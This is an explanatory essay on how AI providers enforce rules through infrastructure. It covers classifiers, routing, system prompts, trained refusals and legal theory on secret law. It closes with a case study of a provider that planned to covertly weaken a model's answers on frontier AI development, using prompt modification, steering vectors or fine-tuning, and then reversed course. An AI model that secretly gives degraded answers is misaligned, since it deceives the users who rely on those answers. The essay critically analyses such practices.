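# AI rules enforced through infrastructure: accountability and the detection of undisclosed policies

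## What does it mean to govern AI through infrastructure?

Companies and governments limit what people can do with artificial intelligence in two ways. They publish rules in laws, contracts and usage policies, and they build limits into the technical systems through which people reach a model: accounts, filters, hidden instructions, the model itself and the chips it runs on. Governing AI through infrastructure means building in the limits. A built-in limit takes effect whether or not anyone has read it, and people can run into it without learning that it exists. When a provider (the company that offers a model to users, directly or through other businesses) enforces a limit without publishing it, the limit is an undisclosed rule, whether or not the company has written it down internally.

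### One request and the limits on its way

Suppose a pharmacology student uploads a research paper on nerve toxins to a chatbot and asks how one of the toxins binds to its target. The provider's systems first check the account. Age, country, subscription and past conduct can affect which models the student may use and how strict the later checks are, so two people who type the same words can get different treatment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model with strong hacking abilities that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk.

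An input classifier, which is a separate program or model, then labels the request, for example as dangerous. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists simple input filters such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Other filters are AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. The classifiers also check files, web search results and stored memories, so the student's uploaded paper could trigger a block that the typed question alone would not.

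The system then uses the classifier's label in routing, the step that sends a request to one model or another. When Opus 5.5's classifiers flag a toxicology request as dual-use, meaning useful for both research and harm, the older Opus 5 answers instead. This is called visible fallback because the student sees a notice of the switch and the name of the model that produced the answer. Covert degradation means deliberately giving a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic at one point limited another of its models, Claude Fable 5, without telling users. Accounts, identity checks, filters and routing together form the access layer between a user and a model.

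Whichever model gets the request, it processes the system prompt first. This is a set of instructions that the provider or an application builder places before the conversation, and the user usually can't see it. If the student is using a tutoring company's app, that company may have told the model to stick to the school syllabus. The student would see a polite refusal but not the instruction that caused it.

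Rules can next be enforced through the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests without a separate filter. This training strongly inclines the model to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its limits, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An output filter may then check the answer while the model is still producing it, in which case the student could see a reply break off halfway.

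All of this runs on processors. A government can restrict who may buy advanced chips, a cloud company can decline to rent them out, and a chip designer could in principle build in a check on location or licence. These limits affect anyone who wants to train or run a model. The student may never notice them, or may notice only that nobody offers a certain service.

The tutoring app reaches the model through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests. Anthropic's API does not switch a flagged request to another model by default, so the customer has to set up any fallback. The API returns a success code and a field giving the reason the answer stopped. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal are both labeled "refusal", with a further field to identify the classifier. The tutoring company can therefore find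 out which layer acted, but the student knows only what the company chooses to display.

### Where the idea comes from

Lawyers worked out most of the relevant concepts before modern chatbots existed. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1997) argued that network designs, technical standards and system configurations, as well as law, impose rules about information on the people who use them. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to recognise these technical rules as a distinct body of rules and make use of it.

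In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) described four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law threatens punishment after the fact, as do social norms, though a community enforces those. Markets constrain through price. Architecture, the physical world as people find it or have made it, constrains directly, as when a highway between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart. Online, code, which for Lessig included both software and hardware, plays the role of architecture. For example, a site regulates its visitors by requiring a password. Cohen (2023) later called the scheme a "simple, flat taxonomy", and the constraints do overlap in practice, since a provider may write a filter because a law requires it or because advertisers do. Lessig allowed for some of this overlap, arguing that the internet has no fixed nature and that governments can therefore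 push its designers to make it easier or harder to control.

Lessig also saw that code can work unnoticed. If a guard wrote down your name at a shop door and an employee followed you along the shelves, you would notice and could shop elsewhere. A website can track you in the same way without your knowing. Lessig was writing about surveillance, but his reasoning also applies to restrictions, because people cannot object to a restriction or go elsewhere if they have no way of noticing it.

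Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, argued that comparing software to architecture understates what software can do. Software is automated, like a wall, because it needs no human to apply it, and immediate, because it prevents an act instead of punishing it. But it is also plastic, which a wall is not, because programmers can build nearly any rule that they can describe precisely. Grimmelmann's example, a virtual soda machine that serves only customers who have never hit or shaken another vending machine, was a joke, but Anthropic now factors "account trust signals" into its safeguards.

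Of the consequences Grimmelmann drew, those about opacity matter most here. Users see which of their requests are allowed or refused, but not the rule that separates them, so systematic discrimination is hard for any one user to detect. Users may also not realise that someone made a decision. Most streaming players of the time had no button for saving a file, usually to suit copyright holders, but people could easily assume that streaming did not allow it. Users also cannot always tell who made a decision. A "not found" message may come from a typing error, a broken connection or a deleted page. Similarly, the refusal the student received may come from a classifier, the tutoring company's instructions or the model's weights.

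One part of the account needs adjusting for AI. Grimmelmann placed software at the rules end of a scale running from standards, which call for judgement, to rules, which fix results in advance. But "dual-use toxicology" is clearly a standard, and a classifier applies it by statistical judgement, with false positives that Anthropic acknowledges. Grimmelmann partly anticipated this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not say why it chose one move over another. The rule a program implements is the whole program, and there may be no shorter version that a person could state. The same is true of a trained classifier, so Anthropic can publish the topics the classifier covers but not its exact boundary in a form readers could use.

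*Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) distinguishes legal rules, which set out what people ought to do but leave them able to do otherwise, from technological management, which changes what they can do. There is a spectrum between the two. A surveillance camera is at the soft end because it supports a rule that people can still break. At the hard end, the forbidden option is removed, as when airline passengers can reach the plane only through the security zone. The layers in the student's request fall at different points on this spectrum. Offline monitoring of accounts is soft, a classifier that blocks outright is hard, and a trained refusal that fails against about one jailbreak attempt in twelve is somewhere in between.

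Brownsword also recalled a proposal by American officials for cars that would not run unless the occupants wore seat belts. The officials estimated that this would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries. Congress rejected the idea in 1974, after a debate in which liberty counted for more than safety. Legislators could debate this rule, and a driver whose car would not start could hardly have missed it. Legal regulation assumes such awareness. As *Legal Regulation and Technological Management* points out, a system that guides conduct by rules presupposes people who can understand them. An undisclosed rule in a filter works without guiding anyone or needing anyone to understand it.

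### Four cases that look alike

To the student, a vague or missing answer about nerve toxins looks much the same whatever caused it. There are at least four possible causes, and arguments about "secret rules" in AI often confuse them.

The provider may have published a rule and enforced it through code, as Anthropic did with its list of topics that trigger fallback. But the code may not match the published text. Opus 5.5 remains available for "everyday health and educational questions", while dual-use toxicology triggers fallback, and the student's question could plausibly count as either. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the equivalent safeguards on Fable 5 as "intentionally broad", so some harmless requests will trigger fallback too.

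A provider may write a rule but keep it internal, in a policy memo, a filter's configuration or a system prompt. Users cannot read the rule, but employees can argue over it, leak it or give it to a court.

A rule may also exist only as trained behaviour. Suppose the developer's staff consistently give low marks to detailed answers about toxins, and training then steers the model away from them. The developer wanted this result. Yet no document states the limit, and an investigator who asked for the policy would get nothing, though the marks and the weights would still hold evidence of it. (Training can equally serve a rule that the developer has published. What sets this case apart is the absence of any text.)

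Finally, a pattern in a model's answers may be unintended. A model may explain toxins badly in Portuguese because its training data included few Portuguese pharmacology texts. Grimmelmann observed that almost every program makes decisions that its creator neither expected nor intended, and this is normal for models with billions of learned parameters. Such a pattern can do as much harm as a rule, but it is not a rule, so finding one does not by itself prove that the provider has a policy. It starts to become a choice, however, if the provider learns of it, could correct it and decides to leave it alone.

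### Accountability, and six questions

"Accountability" is a loose word. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call it to account. Only the mechanism is definite enough to check for. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, but some consequence must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

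Publishing a rule does not by itself make an AI provider accountable, because transparency gives a forum information to use but does not create the forum. A provider may still be accountable for a rule the public cannot see if a regulator can inspect the rule, question it and order a change. This does not settle when secrecy is justified. Bovens was writing about European public authorities, whose officials often have a formal duty to answer to a forum. A private company has such a duty only where a law, a contract or public pressure creates one.

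With this definition in hand, six questions make it possible to compare limits at different layers:

1. Is the rule written down anywhere?
2. Has the provider published it?
3. Does the affected person learn that a limit was applied?
4. Does that person get a reason?
5. Is there an appeal?
6. Can an outsider test the rule?

The first two separate a published rule from an internal one, and both from a limit that nobody wrote down. They cannot separate trained behaviour from an accident, because neither is based on a written rule. That distinction depends on what the developer intended. The next three concern the individual. The last concerns everyone else, because an outsider who can test a limit can also check whether the provider's account of it is true.

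When a student using Claude directly asks a question about toxins and is switched from Opus 5.5 to another model, a notice tells them about the switch. Anthropic has published its rule in outline, but not exactly where the classifier draws the line. A real appeal is harder to find. The student can edit the message and try again, or send feedback, but Anthropic uses feedback to refine its safeguards, not to rule on the student's own case. Its life sciences verification programme accepts organisations that do legitimate research, so it is of little use to one person with a homework question.

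Outsiders can test for undisclosed rules, but it is laborious. They can send many variants of a question and note which ones fall back. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers stop before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but researchers who probe the boundary in good faith pay it too. The difficulty of inferring the rule is a larger obstacle than the charge. Grimmelmann cited results from computational learning theory showing that in many circumstances it is infeasible to derive a general rule just by observing its results in particular cases. An outsider may therefore establish that a limit exists, and roughly where, without ever being able to say what the rule is.

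## Why should an enforced rule be public, and when may it be secret?

If a provider published its rules, outsiders would not have to infer them. Legal scholars have already debated at length whether governments should publish their rules, and a version of the same question arises for providers. Some of the scholars' arguments apply to any organisation that enforces rules, while others depend on powers that only a state has.

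### Publicity and congruence

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of why rules must be public. Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) describes an inept king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, which the blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists. The two most relevant here are a failure of publicity, when the ruler does not make the rules available to the people who have to follow them, and a failure of congruence, when officials do not administer the rules as announced. Rex can also fail by writing rules that nobody understands, or by changing them so often that his subjects cannot plan around them.

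*Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) had earlier discussed both problems as they arose in Nazi Germany. According to one report, a secret enactment had made the mass killings in the concentration camps "lawful". Fuller wrote that there could be "no greater legal monstrosity than a secret statute", and asked whether anyone would want postwar courts to search Hitler's files for unpublished laws and use them to decide citizens' rights.

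But a government can defeat a published law without passing a secret one. Fuller pointed out that in Nazi Germany, unpublished instructions to officials could impose an outrageous reading on any statute, so in a sense the meaning of every law was secret. His main case concerned a soldier who criticised Hitler to his wife during a one-day visit home in 1944. She reported him, and a military court sentenced him to death, though the army sent him back to the front instead. One of the statutes in his case covered only public remarks, but the Nazi courts generally ignored that limit, so a careful reader of the statute would have been wrong about what it allowed.

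Ordinary governments have a milder form of the problem. Fuller thought it was most likely to arise with unpublished administrative directions, which officials often sincerely regard as internal matters even when they affect citizens' rights. A provider's engineers could easily think of a filter's settings the same way. *Government in Ignorance of the Law*, a 1930s plea for better publication of American regulations, opens with the remark that no tyrant was ever cruel enough to punish people for disobeying orders he had kept from them.

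### Secret law in democracies

Democracies can have secret law too. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill defines it as legal authorities that require compliance but "are classified or otherwise withheld from the public", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Rudesill's *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) found secret law in all three branches of the US federal government. Congress, for instance, governs some national security programmes through classified addenda to its reports, and references to these addenda in published statutes had risen sharply. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the US government has not published 42 percent of its binding agreements with other countries.

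Such secrecy can hide misconduct, and the people who decide whether to keep a rule secret are often the ones its publication would embarrass. For nine months in 2003, the Bush administration followed a classified legal memo on torture that in effect let it ignore laws Congress had passed. Senator Russ Feingold wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*Government in secret*) that nothing in the memo could harm national security. Condon (2014) argues in *Illegal Secrets* that officials have a strong incentive to hide unlawful conduct and a record of doing so.

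According to *Secret Law Revisited* (Nelson, 2019), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that secret law calls into question the citizen's duty to obey, because the state knows what the law is and the citizen does not. Nelson also distinguishes secrecy from obscurity. A law that few people happen to know about is neither secret nor necessarily objectionable, but obscurity becomes a form of secrecy when it frustrates citizens' evident need for information. The English jurist Blackstone gave the example of Caligula, who was said to have written his laws in tiny letters and hung them on high pillars. A provider that mentions a limit only deep in a technical document may be doing something similar, depending on how likely the affected users are to find it.

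### Rules that change in the coding

An undisclosed rule can also arise by accident, when programmers translate a published rule into code. Citron studied this in American public administration in *Technological Due Process* (2008). An agency must normally give notice and a hearing when it decides one person's case, and let the public take part when it makes a general rule. Citron argued that automated systems decide cases and make rules at the same time, without the safeguards required for either.

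Colorado's public benefits system was the worst of Citron's cases. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. The system broke Colorado law by refusing food stamps to people with past drug problems, and federal law by giving them to college students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. It made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in all. A newspaper reported the cancer rule in 2005, but the state took about two years to fix it. Meanwhile, benefits workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors.

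These workers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but many errors still got through. Citron attributed this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when people suspect a malfunction. Citron also warned that a less dramatic distortion would be more likely to stay hidden.

The same thing can happen at an AI company when a policy team writes "no help with malware" and engineers turn the phrase into example requests, labels and a cut-off score. At each step, someone decides a question the policy left open. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) advised lawmakers to consider writing more specific rules so that coders do not fill such gaps themselves. An AI provider could apply this advice to its own policies.

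### Which arguments apply to a private company?

A state can imprison people, and most people cannot easily leave it, whereas a chatbot company can usually do no more than withhold a service that the customer may be able to find elsewhere. Citron noted Grimmelmann's view that opaque software is unproblematic when it regulates online markets or the use of copyrighted media. The arguments for making rules public therefore need to be sorted by whether they apply to companies as well as states.

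The demand for congruence also applies in full to companies, because it depends on what a company has told people and not on how much power it has over them. A provider that publishes one rule and enforces another misleads its customers, as a shop does when it mislabels its goods.

The argument that people deserve fair warning of a rule applies in part to AI systems. Warning matters most when people are penalized for breaking a rule they could not have known. A filter that only blocks a request prevents the act without punishing anyone. But if the provider also suspends accounts or reports users to the police, people need to know beforehand what triggers these penalties. They also need a warning when they will rely on the answer, because a hospital pharmacist who isn't told that an answer was deliberately weakened may act on it.

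The democratic argument against secret rules is weaker for companies than for governments. In testimony to the Senate, a witness from the Federation of American Scientists objected that secret law "excludes the public from the deliberative process". Citizens can claim a part in that process because the government acts in their name, but customers have no equal claim over a company's product decisions. This changes if officials asked for the limit, because a government could otherwise use a company to impose a rule that it would have had to publish as a law.

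Kutz's concern with obedience also needs adapting, since nobody has a moral duty to obey a filter. But users do accept a contract, and a company can hardly claim they agreed to a term it kept from them.

How much this matters depends on the alternatives. If a user can easily switch to an equally good model without the limit, the limit resembles a shop's decision not to stock something. If every strong model has the same limit, or if a school or employer has chosen the model, the provider is more like a state. Competition reduces a company's need to justify its rules, but the company still needs to disclose that they exist, because people will not leave over a limit they don't know about.

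### The case for secrecy

In a passage quoted in *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, even Fuller accepted that a legislature might have to keep the details of a law secret, for example when it paid for military research, but treated this as a "grim necessity". For rules that detect wrongdoing, the case for secrecy is broader and more routine.

One reason to keep a rule secret is to prevent gaming, which means changing one's behaviour to satisfy a test without changing what the test is meant to measure. Kroll and colleagues gave the example of the American tax agency, which may look for signs in tax returns that went along with evasion in the past. If it published the signs, tax cheats would avoid them, and the signs would no longer predict evasion. The same holds for any proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. For example, a provider cannot observe malicious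 intent, so a filter has to rely on wording, account history and other clues.

Kroll and colleagues observed that people are more likely to manipulate a proxy that is easy to change and only weakly related to what it stands for than one that is hard to change or closely related to it. In a cyber filter, a rule giving more access to verified employees of security firms would lose little effectiveness if published, because few attackers could get such a job. But a rule based on particular phrases would be nearly useless once attackers had read it.

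Gaming can hurt the public as well as the company. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, notes that an estimated $65 billion industry already works to raise websites in search results. If a law forced Google to reveal how its ranking works, this industry could game the ranking far more effectively, and people would get worse results.

Publishing some details would also help attackers directly. For example, attackers could use a list of the software flaws that a cyber filter watches for to choose which flaws to try.

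Speed is another reason for secrecy. Engineers keep changing spam filters and intrusion detection systems in response to spammers and attackers, and some learning systems update after every decision, so any disclosure is immediately out of date. When a new attack appears overnight, a provider has good reason to block it first and write the policy afterwards. If the provider had to consult the public before each change, it would always be behind.

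These reasons justify a good deal of secrecy, but secrecy is less effective against attackers than it might seem. An attacker needs to find only one wording that gets through and can keep trying, whereas an auditor needs to know the whole boundary between what the rule blocks and what it allows. Hiding that boundary may therefore delay a persistent attacker but stop an honest researcher altogether. A provider that relies on secrecy should have some idea of how long the delay will last.

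### The case for code

Code also has an advantage that does not depend on secrecy. Citron reports that supporters of automation argue that a system interprets a rule the same way in every case. Officials do not, because they get tired and have favourites, and their biases can be difficult to find and root out, as Kroll and colleagues note. A programmer can fix a computational process in advance, and someone else can check it later.

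Kroll and colleagues propose procedural regularity as a goal. A system has it when it applies the same rule to everyone and its operator settled and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect. Someone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision, and no interested party may control any random choices. A system can meet all these conditions while its rule stays secret. Procedural regularity protects against a provider that quietly treats a critic or a competitor worse than other users, but it does not make the rule a good one.

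Consistency can also spread mistakes. A caseworker who misread the law on cancer patients would have harmed only their own clients, but Colorado's system applied the mistake across the state. A correction also reaches everyone at once, which is a reason to make mistakes easy to find. A trained classifier is less consistent than supporters of automation assume, since it may score two wordings of the same question differently.

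### Why publishing source code does not settle the matter

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the code, even when the code is the rule, is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability.

Publishing the code is not enough, because most people cannot read code and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code. Machine learning makes this harder, because the code shows only how the system learns, while the rule comes from the data. Published code also does not prove that the operator used it in a particular case. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lottery that assigns random numbers to its participants. Even if everyone could read the program, a dishonest operator could rerun it until the person they wanted won.

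Publication is not necessary either, because overseers often work with partial information. Courts decide cases without seeing illegally obtained evidence, and they may keep classified material and juvenile records out of view. Kroll and colleagues also describe cryptographic methods by which an operator can prove certain facts about a decision without revealing the whole rule. However, they call it "socially unacceptable" to disclose nothing about the basis for a decision.

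Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. A filter might apply the same rule to everybody and still block far more legitimate questions from non-native English speakers. Only a comparison of results would reveal this, so outsiders need some way to examine results even if the provider can prove that it followed its own rule.

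### Partial disclosure

The most useful compromise between full publication and silence is to publish the rule but not the detection threshold. The rule describes the conduct that the provider forbids, and the threshold is the amount of evidence at which the system acts. In tax law, for example, the duty to declare income is public, but the signs that prompt an audit are not. People who change their behaviour because they have read the rule are complying with it, while those who change it because they have read the threshold may only be evading detection.

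A weakness of this compromise is that the threshold can block much more than the published rule forbids. A provider could forbid "help with cyberattacks" but set its filter's threshold so low that it blocks most questions about network security. In practice, the threshold would determine what a student of network security can ask. Like Fuller's unpublished instructions to officials, it would change what the rule means without changing its text. A provider that keeps its threshold secret should therefore publish how the threshold affects legitimate users.

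Another compromise is to disclose the details only to a trusted overseer. Rudesill's brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016) proposes that Congress should see all secret law, and that the Justice Department could post a public notice whenever it issues a secret opinion, so that citizens can ask Congress to review it. *Secret Law (2018)* also argues that the scope of secret law should not be secret. For AI, the overseer might be a regulator or an independent auditor. It would need technical skill, which courts often lack, and the power to demand changes. It would also need some independence from the rule-makers. Congress is an awkward overseer of secret law because it writes some of that law itself. An overseer does not help users plan around a rule, so this arrangement suits a rule's thresholds better than the rule itself.

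A provider can also disclose after a delay. Rudesill suggests that secret laws should expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years. Four years would be too long for AI filters, since most models go out of use sooner. The delay should depend on how long the details remain useful to an attacker. An attack pattern that no longer works could become public within weeks, unless it also reveals how the current filter works. Delayed disclosure lets outsiders judge a provider's past conduct, but it comes too late to help anyone who has already relied on a wrong answer.

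### A cyber-misuse filter, part by part

Suppose a filter scores each request for how likely it is to assist a cyberattack, and blocks requests above a certain score. In this invented example, 100 of a million daily requests come from attackers. With a high threshold, the filter catches 70 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, or about 1,000. With a lower threshold, it catches 95 but wrongly blocks 2%, or about 20,000. Lowering the threshold therefore stops 25 more malicious requests a day but blocks about 19,000 more legitimate ones.

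That is a policy choice, and people can debate it without knowing the score at which the filter blocks a request. The provider can publish the error rates, and attackers will learn little from them about how to word a request. The provider can sort the other parts of the filter into public and secret in a similar way.

| Part of the filter | Who should know | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct that the provider forbids | Everyone | People need it in order to comply |
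| The material it checks, such as files and account history | Everyone | It affects privacy and reveals little about evasion |
| The consequences, such as refusal, a weaker model or suspension | Everyone | Users need fair warning of penalties |
| The fact that it acted on a request | The user concerned | Users cannot otherwise appeal or look elsewhere |
| How often it blocks legitimate requests | Everyone | It shows what the threshold costs users |
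| The exact threshold | An overseer | Attackers could stay just below it |
| Warning signs and attack patterns | An overseer, then everyone once they are obsolete | They are cheap to avoid while in use |
| Emergency blocks | An overseer at once, everyone after a fixed period | The threat may move faster than the policy |

The hardest entry is the notice to the user. An attacker learns from each notice that a wording has failed, so a provider has some reason to withhold it. But attackers are rare. In the example above, more than 90% of blocked requests are legitimate even with the high threshold, and more than 99% are with the lower one, so withholding notices would mislead mostly innocent users. A provider can state that a cyber safeguard stopped the request without revealing the score or the signs behind it. This gives innocent users what they need, and an attacker learns little beyond what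 a refusal already shows. There may be exceptions, such as an active police investigation, but these concern particular people and do not justify hiding the practice from everyone.

### When the written rule does not describe the practice

A sceptic could object that there is little point in demanding published policies because they are often inaccurate. The evidence of inaccuracy is strong. Colorado's benefits laws were public, but the computer did not follow them. Kroll and colleagues observe that people can still wonder whether a rule was used in their own case, however transparent it is. A published policy may even do harm if users trust it and stop checking.

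But in the Colorado case, Citron could call the system's rules incorrect only because there were statutes and regulations to compare them with. If the code had been the only rule, the refusal to cover cancer patients would have been the state's policy rather than an error. Similarly, without a published rule, an auditor can report that a model refuses certain questions but has no stated commitment to judge the refusals against. The objection is therefore a reason to test whether systems follow their published rules, and to expect that they sometimes won't.

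## What happened when Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5 without telling users?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a limit that it had described publicly but did not intend to mention to the people it affected. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use. Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra safeguards so that it could offer the model to everyone else.

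The launch post listed safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's output). Flagged requests would visibly fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, according to the launch post as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

Anthropic described a fourth area only in the 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Section 1.5 covered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems for the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and the design of those chips. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage the next day in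 *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent no more requests than average and accounted for all the affected traffic, Fable 5 would have weakened its answers to at least 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more requests than average, which would lower that share.

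### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods after the words "such as", so there may have been others. It did not explain in the passage how it would apply them, but the techniques are well known.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. The provider's software could add an instruction to the user's message, such as to give only general advice, or remove part of it. The user's screen would still show the original message.

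Steering vectors change a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, but leave the prompt and the weights the same. To isolate a trait such as thoroughness, researchers can run the model on contrasting examples, such as thorough and superficial answers, and subtract the average activations for one group from those for the other. The result is a vector, v, that roughly represents the trait. On later requests, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations h, so that the next layer receives h + αv. The number α sets the direction and strength of the change.

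Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of numbers and leaves nearly all of the original weights unchanged. In one common version, the model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together could contain only 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A provider could train such an add-on to weaken the model's answers on certain subjects and switch it on only for flagged requests.

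With all three methods, the answer still appears under Fable 5's name. Someone who sees a fallback notice can judge the answer accordingly, rephrase the request or try a competitor. Covert degradation takes these choices away. An engineer who followed weakened advice on a training run might spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, so even a refusal would have served them better.

### Why limit this work, and why hide it?

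Anthropic explained in the card that it imposed the limit because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain the customers most willing to break those terms.

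In a later post from its ClaudeDevs account, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limit. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the post. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives". This is the gaming argument for secrecy, used to justify withholding the notice rather than the rule.

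The argument has some force. A researcher whose work only resembles frontier development might well prefer a tiny chance of a hidden limit to a much larger chance of a visible one. But users flagged by mistake would not know to complain, so Anthropic would lose reports that could show where the safeguard was failing. Outsiders also could not check whether false positives were as rare as Anthropic expected. The uncertainty would affect far more people than the limit, because anyone working on machine learning who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could suspect the safeguard, and nothing on the screen would show whether it was the cause.

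### The criticism

Someone quoted the passage on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, 52 minutes after a link to the card appeared there in the thread *System Card*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that criticism followed from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected mainly to the concealment. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible cyber and biology filters, though they could be frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic had not simply built a classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests.

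Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called Anthropic's approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. In a post quoted by Goldman, he also wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic's own documents give some support to the suspicion of a commercial motive. The contents list of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes a heading that refers to "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's API documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, defines the category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. None of this shows that the safety reason was insincere. A company that believes its rivals are less careful has both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the same limit, and outsiders cannot separate the two by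 watching what the safeguard does. However, the limit fit the safety reason only loosely, because Anthropic's stated worry was about developers with weak safeguards, while the limit, as described, targeted topics rather than developers.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the nonprofit research group fast.ai, objected that the limit was one-sided. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Howard proposed instead that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else has access (Fortune, 2026). The frontier then could not advance, he argued, by definition. But a follower could overtake the leader and push the frontier forward, and the proposal would help the less careful developers Anthropic said it feared. Howard was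 right, though, that Anthropic's limit slowed other companies' work and not its own.

Other critics doubted that the limit would stay narrow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined Fable 5 "becoming a bit dumb" when asked for help with the AI side of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic had described a much narrower limit, but because the safeguard was hidden, neither he nor anyone else outside the company could check which requests it affected.

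### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as a result. It did not say how many more, but even a tenfold increase over the original estimate would have affected only 0.3% of traffic. Each error also did less harm, because a wrongly flagged user would now get an answer from a good model and know which model it was.

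The change addressed the objection to concealment but not the others. Anthropic still restricted the work while using its own model for it. Willison welcomed the news but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would have been much better. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

### Two versions of Section 1.5

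Anthropic published a revised card on 11 June. Willison and Lambert copied the original passage, so readers can still compare the two versions.

| | Original, 9 June | Revised, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable 5 gives a less effective answer | An Opus model answers in the apps; the API blocks the request by default |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or, in the API, a reason for the refusal |
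| Methods named | Prompt modification, steering vectors, PEFT | Classifiers that trigger fallback |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No figure |
| Assurance | It "will not affect the vast majority of coding work" | It "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research" |

The target, the three examples and the appeal to the terms of service barely changed. Anthropic removed the estimate, understandably, since it applied to a narrower safeguard. But Anthropic did not replace it, so readers can no longer learn from the section how often the limit applies. Anthropic also weakened the assurance from "will not" to "should not", but extended it to cover AI research as well as coding.

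Anthropic recorded the revision in a changelog at the front of the card. In the entry, it acknowledges an earlier version of the safeguards, lists the sections that changed and links to the ClaudeDevs post. It also says it removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguards because the footnote was no longer relevant. This is better than a silent edit, but the entry leaves out the fact that the earlier safeguard was invisible, the three methods and the 0.03% estimate. Anyone who wants to read the rule as it stood on 9 June has to rely on other people's copies.

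### Would anyone have found the limit without the card?

Anthropic had published the rule limiting the model, though only in a document that few customers would read. It concealed each use of the rule, so the people affected would have received no notice or reason and would have had nothing definite to appeal against.

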